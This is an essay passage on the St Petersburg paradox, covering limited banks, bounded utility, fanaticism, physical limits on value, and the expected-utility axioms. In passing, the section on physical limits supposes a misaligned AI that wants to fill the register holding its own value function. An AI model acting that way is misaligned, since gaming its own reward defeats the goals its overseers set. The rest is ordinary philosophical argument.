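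A limited bank is not enough to resolve the paradox for a player who maximizes expected value but is unsure how large the bank is. Hájek and Smithson don't give this example, but it extends their point to cases where every possible bank is finite. If the bank holds W dollars, the game's fair price is at most a dollar more than log2 W. The player's price is the average of the fair prices for all possible banks, weighted by how probable she thinks each bank is, so it is finite only if the expected value of log2 W is finite.

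To keep the arithmetic simple, let the bank hold 2^k dollars, where k is a positive whole number. The game's fair price is then k + 1 dollars. The result depends on how fast the probabilities fall as k increases.

| Probability of 2^k dollars is proportional to | Chance that the bank holds only $2 | Chance that it holds $1.1 trillion or more | Player's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2^k | 50% | 1 in 550 billion | $3.00 |
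| 1/k^3 | 83% | 1 in 3,750 | $2.37 |
| 1/k^2 | 61% | 1 in 65 | infinite |

In the first row, the size of the bank is like a St Petersburg prize, since it doubles as its probability halves. The expected size of the bank is infinite, yet the game is worth only $3 because the price depends on the logarithm of the bank's size, which has an expected value of 2.

In the last row, every possible bank is finite, and more often than not it holds only $2. But the average of k + 1 is still infinite, because it contains the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without bound. Even someone certain that the bank has a limit can therefore face the same problem as Shapley's disbelieving player, whose confidence in being paid fell too slowly as the prizes grew.

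A defender may fairly object that nobody should hold such beliefs. These beliefs give about one chance in 440 to a bank of more than 2^265 dollars, which is not far short of a dollar for every atom in the observable universe. If the player treated every bank above that size as holding exactly 2^265 dollars, her price would be about $5.35, so the infinite price comes entirely from banks that could not exist. More realistic beliefs, in which each doubling of the bank cuts the probability by at least some fixed proportion, always give a finite price.

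But expected value is a rule for acting on beliefs and does not determine which beliefs to have, so the defender needs a separate argument for the realistic ones. Even if the player is nearly sure of the probabilities in the first row, a one-in-a-billion chance that those in the last row are correct makes her price infinite again.

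## Limited prizes, bounded utility and fanaticism

A limit on the bank matters only if the bank pays in something that can run out. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger observed that larger prizes can make up for the declining usefulness of money. If a player's utility is the square root of her winnings, for example, a prize of 4^n dollars is worth 2^n units to her, and the game's expected utility is infinite again. Modern authors usually state the prizes in utility instead of money. In their version, as the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes it, a player whose first heads comes on toss n receives something worth 2^n units on her own utility scale.

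A ceiling on utility does limit the value of this game. Suppose no outcome can be worth more than M units to the player. Heads on toss n is then worth the smaller of 2^n and M. This is the same expression as for winnings against a finite bank, with M in place of the bankroll W, so the same price formula applies and the game is worth slightly less than log2 M + 1 units.

Cramer proposed such a ceiling in 1728, in the letter to Nicolaus Bernoulli in which he restated the game with a coin. He wrote that a prodigious prize would please him no more than 10 or 20 million coins, and for convenience he set the limit at 2^24, or 16,777,216. With a first prize of one coin, the game is then worth 13 coins. Cramer noticed that the sum is the same whether prizes above the limit give him no more pleasure or he never receives them. He also admitted that the assumption wasn't quite right, because 100 million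 coins would please him more than 10 million, though not ten times more.

Daniel Bernoulli at first thought they needed to know how much the other player could pay, as he wrote to Nicolaus in January 1731, more than thirty years before Fontaine's solution. Nicolaus had already rejected this approach. He asked what a person bound to offer the game should pay to get out of it.

The two limits give the same price, but doubt affects them differently. A player can be wrong about how much a bank can pay, whereas Cramer needed only to "consult with" himself to find his ceiling. For a player who values every dollar equally, even a one-in-a-billion chance of an unlimited bank makes the game infinitely valuable. But if her utility stops rising at 10^80 dollars, a game with an unlimited bank is worth only $267 to her, so a one-in-a-billion chance of such a bank adds less than a ten-thousandth of a cent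 to the price.

### Why the small price does not carry over

Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure finite good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is so large that a gamble offering it at that probability is better than the sure good. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* introduces the view with a choice between two charities. A $2,000 gift to one will certainly save a life by paying for bednets against malaria. The other studies whether positronium, an exotic form of matter, could sustain blissful minds in the distant future, and the same gift has a minute chance of creating infinitely many such lives. A fanatic funds the research, and would still do so if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

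Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that, for someone who maximizes expected value, fanaticism is equivalent to having no ceiling on value. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize beats a sure good only if the prize is worth more than a trillion times as much, and such a prize always exists if value has no ceiling. If the ceiling is M units, no prize can justify giving up a sure good of v units for a chance smaller than v/M.

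A ceiling therefore rules out fanaticism, but its height determines how much this matters in practice. In the St Petersburg game, doubling the limit adds only one unit to the game's value, because the player is half as likely to reach the new top prize. In a single bet at fixed odds, her chance of winning stays the same, so doubling the top prize doubles the value of the bet.

| Utility ceiling | Value of the St Petersburg game | Value of a 10^-12 chance of the top prize | Smallest chance of the top prize worth a sure 1,000 units |
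|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 30.86 | 0.001 | 1 in 10^6 |
| 10^12 | 40.82 | 1 | 1 in 10^9 |
| 10^20 | 67.36 | 10^8 | 1 in 10^17 |
| 10^80 | 266.69 | 10^68 | 1 in 10^77 |

A person whose utility is capped at 10^80 units would pay no more than 267 units to play the St Petersburg game. Yet she would give up a guaranteed 10^67 units for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the best possible outcome. She doesn't meet the definition of a fanatic, but she would act like one in almost any choice she could face.

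She could avoid this if her confidence in a promise fell at least as fast as the reward grew, as the probabilities do in the St Petersburg game. Even an astronomical promise would then be worth only a modest amount to her. But this assumption is a claim about evidence, like the disbelief Shapley attributed to a rational gambler. It would have to hold for every possible source of enormous value, including scientific research, where nobody has promised anything.

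### A limit from physics

Physics may limit how large a prize can be. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the upper limit of value?*, argue that any decision can create only finite value if current physics is broadly right. Nothing travels faster than light, and the universe's expansion is accelerating, so anything beyond about 14.5 billion light-years is permanently out of reach. A region of that size contains finite matter and can store only finite information. People can therefore bring about only finitely many states of the world, and finite numbers are enough to rank them.

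They argue that even someone who would never trade a human life for any number of bananas doesn't need to assign the life infinite value. The Milky Way has enough mass for about 2 × 10^43 bananas, so valuing a life at one banana more than that captures the preference.

The argument gives a finite but large limit. In one estimate, people make up the entire mass of the Milky Way and each produces $1 million of value a year, for a total of about $4 × 10^51 over the next 100,000 years. To someone who values every dollar equally, the St Petersburg game with that sum as its top prize would be worth about $172, but a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning the sum outright would be worth $4 × 10^39.

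Sandberg and Manheim's limit on information is far higher. The space within reach over the same period could store at most 10^134 bits, enough to write a number with about 3 × 10^133 digits. They doubt that anyone would value merely storing a large number, except perhaps a misaligned AI that wanted to fill the register containing its own value function. But if utility could reach that number, even the truncated St Petersburg game would be worth about 10^134 units, because its value grows with the logarithm of the limit.

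A physical limit can be doubted just as a bank's can. Sandberg and Manheim concede that current physics might be mistaken, and that any probability of an error in their argument brings back an infinite expected value. They reply that new theories, such as relativity and quantum mechanics, have tended to add limits rather than remove them. This is a good reason to think that infinite value is unlikely to be possible, but an expected-value maximizer would need to give that possibility a probability of zero to avoid the infinite expectation.

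They also suggest disregarding any event so improbable that no evidence the universe could provide would convince a rational person it had happened. By their generous estimate, this excludes only probabilities below one divided by a number with about 4 × 10^122 digits. The chance that physicists have misunderstood the long-term future of the universe is surely much greater than this threshold. Finally, they question whether people should be neutral about risk when a gamble depends on a question that arises only once, such as which laws of physics are true. They may be right, but anyone who gives up risk neutrality in these cases is no longer maximizing expected value.

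### Whether the axioms require a ceiling

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a rational agent's utility should have a ceiling because the St Petersburg paradox would otherwise return. Peterson goes further in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, where he writes that the best-known sets of axioms for expected utility, those of Frank Ramsey, of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and of Leonard Savage, all imply a ceiling. If so, anyone who accepts any of these sets is committed to a ceiling, whatever they think about the paradox.

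His argument uses the continuity axiom, which requires that if a player prefers C to B and B to A, she finds some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Let A be $1, B be $2 and C be a prize of infinite utility. Any chance of C, however small, makes the gamble better than $2, and with no chance of C she gets only $1. No gamble between them is exactly as good as $2, so no prize can have infinite utility.

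This is correct, but it doesn't follow that utility has a ceiling. Every whole number is finite, and there is still no largest one. Suppose a player values every dollar equally, without limit. A gamble that pays $10^80 with probability 1/(10^80 − 1), and $1 otherwise, is worth exactly $2 to her. The same calculation works for any larger finite prize. If she only has to rank gambles with finitely many outcomes, she can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms without a ceiling on her utility.

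The argument succeeds if she also has to rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Let C be the St Petersburg game, which is worth more to her than any finite sum. Then no gamble that yields either $1 or the game is worth exactly $2, so continuity fails. Beckstead and Thomas trace this point to Arrow. Savage's system includes gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and even *Utility need not be bounded*, an online essay that argues against bounded utility, accepts that his axioms imply it. The essay proposes weaker axioms that allow utility to be unbounded.

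A defender of the finite-bankroll resolution could decline to rank infinite gambles, on the grounds that nobody can offer them. The axioms would then give no reason to bound utility. But even if every possible bank is finite, a player who is unsure of the bank's size may face a gamble with infinitely many outcomes.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe a problem for someone who does rank them. Their example, Lin, values every dollar equally and prefers any gamble that is sure to turn out at least as well as another and might turn out better. The St Petersburg game has no fair price for her, not even an infinite one. She values it above any finite sum, but because it is certain to pay a finite amount, anything she values above every finite sum, such as true love, is better than the game.

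Lin owns a ticket for one St Petersburg game, and a stranger offers her a ticket for another, played with a different coin, plus $100. The trip to make the exchange costs only $50, so she sets out. Before she makes the exchange, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. She values her own unplayed ticket more than any finite sum, so she turns down the $116 and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same after any other result, because every possible prize is finite.

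Lin's preferences violate an infinite version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this version, one option is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good given each possible answer to some question, even if there are infinitely many answers. A utility scale with a ceiling satisfies the principle. Russell and Isaacs do not conclude that utility must have a ceiling, because their principle also allows outcomes of infinite value. It excludes only preferences like Lin's, in which a gamble has a value that no single outcome could have.

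Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics who reject expected value have a similar problem. A fanatic will give up any prize for a 1/2 chance of some larger prize, that prize for a 1/4 chance of a still larger one, that one for a 1/8 chance of one larger again, and so on. A single gamble can offer all these larger prizes with those probabilities. This gamble is at least as good as each of the chances taken alone, so the fanatic must prefer it to every prize it could pay, and would give up whatever she won to play again.

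### The costs of a ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas do not think a ceiling on utility is an easy solution. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her ten times as many years if she accepts a 0.1 per cent reduction in the chance that the ticket works, and he repeats the offer 50,000 times. Each trade looks attractive, but together they leave her with a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and she dies that night. To avoid concluding that the final ticket is better than the first, she must refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements always ends in something better than the start.

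A person who puts a ceiling on the value of additional years eventually refuses a trade. If she values all additional years equally up to 10^10 and gives no value to any beyond that, she stops after ten trades, with a 99 per cent chance of getting the 10^10 years. With a ceiling of 10^80 years, she stops after 80 trades, and her chance is still 92 per cent. But the high ceiling keeps her from ending up with a tiny chance only because each of the devil's trades offers so many more years for such a small drop in probability. She would also give up a certain 10^67 years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^80.

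A ceiling low enough to prevent this leads to strange choices in other cases. Suppose that 10^10 happy years are already almost as good as any larger number. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin. One gives 10^10 happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The other gives 10^80 happy years for heads, but adds one second to the misery for tails. A person this close to her ceiling would choose the first gamble to avoid the extra second.

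If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole world rather than a single life, it also makes present choices depend on the distant past. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 units, and someone can either add one unit for certain or take an even chance of adding three. If the world has no value so far, the gamble is better because it adds 1.5 units on average. If past lives have already contributed 999 units, the sure option brings the total to 1,000, while the gamble gives an average of 999.5. To choose well, they would need to know how good life was in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

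Wilkinson also objects that a ceiling makes choices depend on scale. If both prizes are multiplied by 1,000 in a world with no value so far, the sure option is worth 1,000 units and the gamble only 500, because the ceiling cuts the gamble's prize from 3,000 to 1,000. The preference reverses, although the odds and the ratio of the prizes are the same.

These objections are strongest if, as Wilkinson assumes, every additional good life adds the same value no matter how many there already are. They have much less force against Cramer, who set a limit only on his own enjoyment of money.

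Wilkinson admits that fanaticism is counterintuitive, but replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. This weakens the intuitive case against fanaticism but also the argument from the devil's trades, because the later trades look attractive only if people can trust their intuitions about tiny probabilities of unimaginably long lives.

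Fanatics also have trouble with the principle behind the Egyptian example, that a choice should not depend on what it cannot affect. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines a version of this argument that Beckstead and Thomas base on distant regions of space and time. The principle runs into difficulty when the unaffected part of the world is itself a St Petersburg game.

Let Z be the prize in such a game, and toss one more coin. If it lands heads, X pays 2 units and Y pays twice Z. If it lands tails, X pays twice Z and Y pays 2 units. X, Y and Z all offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they seem equally good. According to the principle, someone who will receive Y anyway should be indifferent between adding X and adding Z. By the same reasoning, someone who will receive Z should be indifferent between adding Y and adding a second payment of Z. So X + Y is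 exactly as good as 2Z, even though X + Y always pays 2 units more.

In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove that once preferences cover St Petersburg gambles, coherence rules out treating two gambles as equally good merely because they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. A fanatic who wants to use the Egyptian example against a ceiling on utility therefore has to restrict the principle that such gambles are equally good, for instance to cases where the past is already settled.

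A ceiling on utility protects a person from doubts about the bank or the laws of physics, but she may also doubt whether value has a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who applies expected utility to this question too, and who prefers one option to another whenever every theory of value she finds at all credible ranks the first at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. By a theorem of John Harsanyi, her utility must then be a weighted sum of the utilities in those theories. If any of them has no ceiling, the sum has none either, and she is a fanatic however little credence she gives that theory. She could preserve the ceiling by following only the theory she finds most probable, but she would then have to ignore an unbounded theory that she thought almost as likely to be true.
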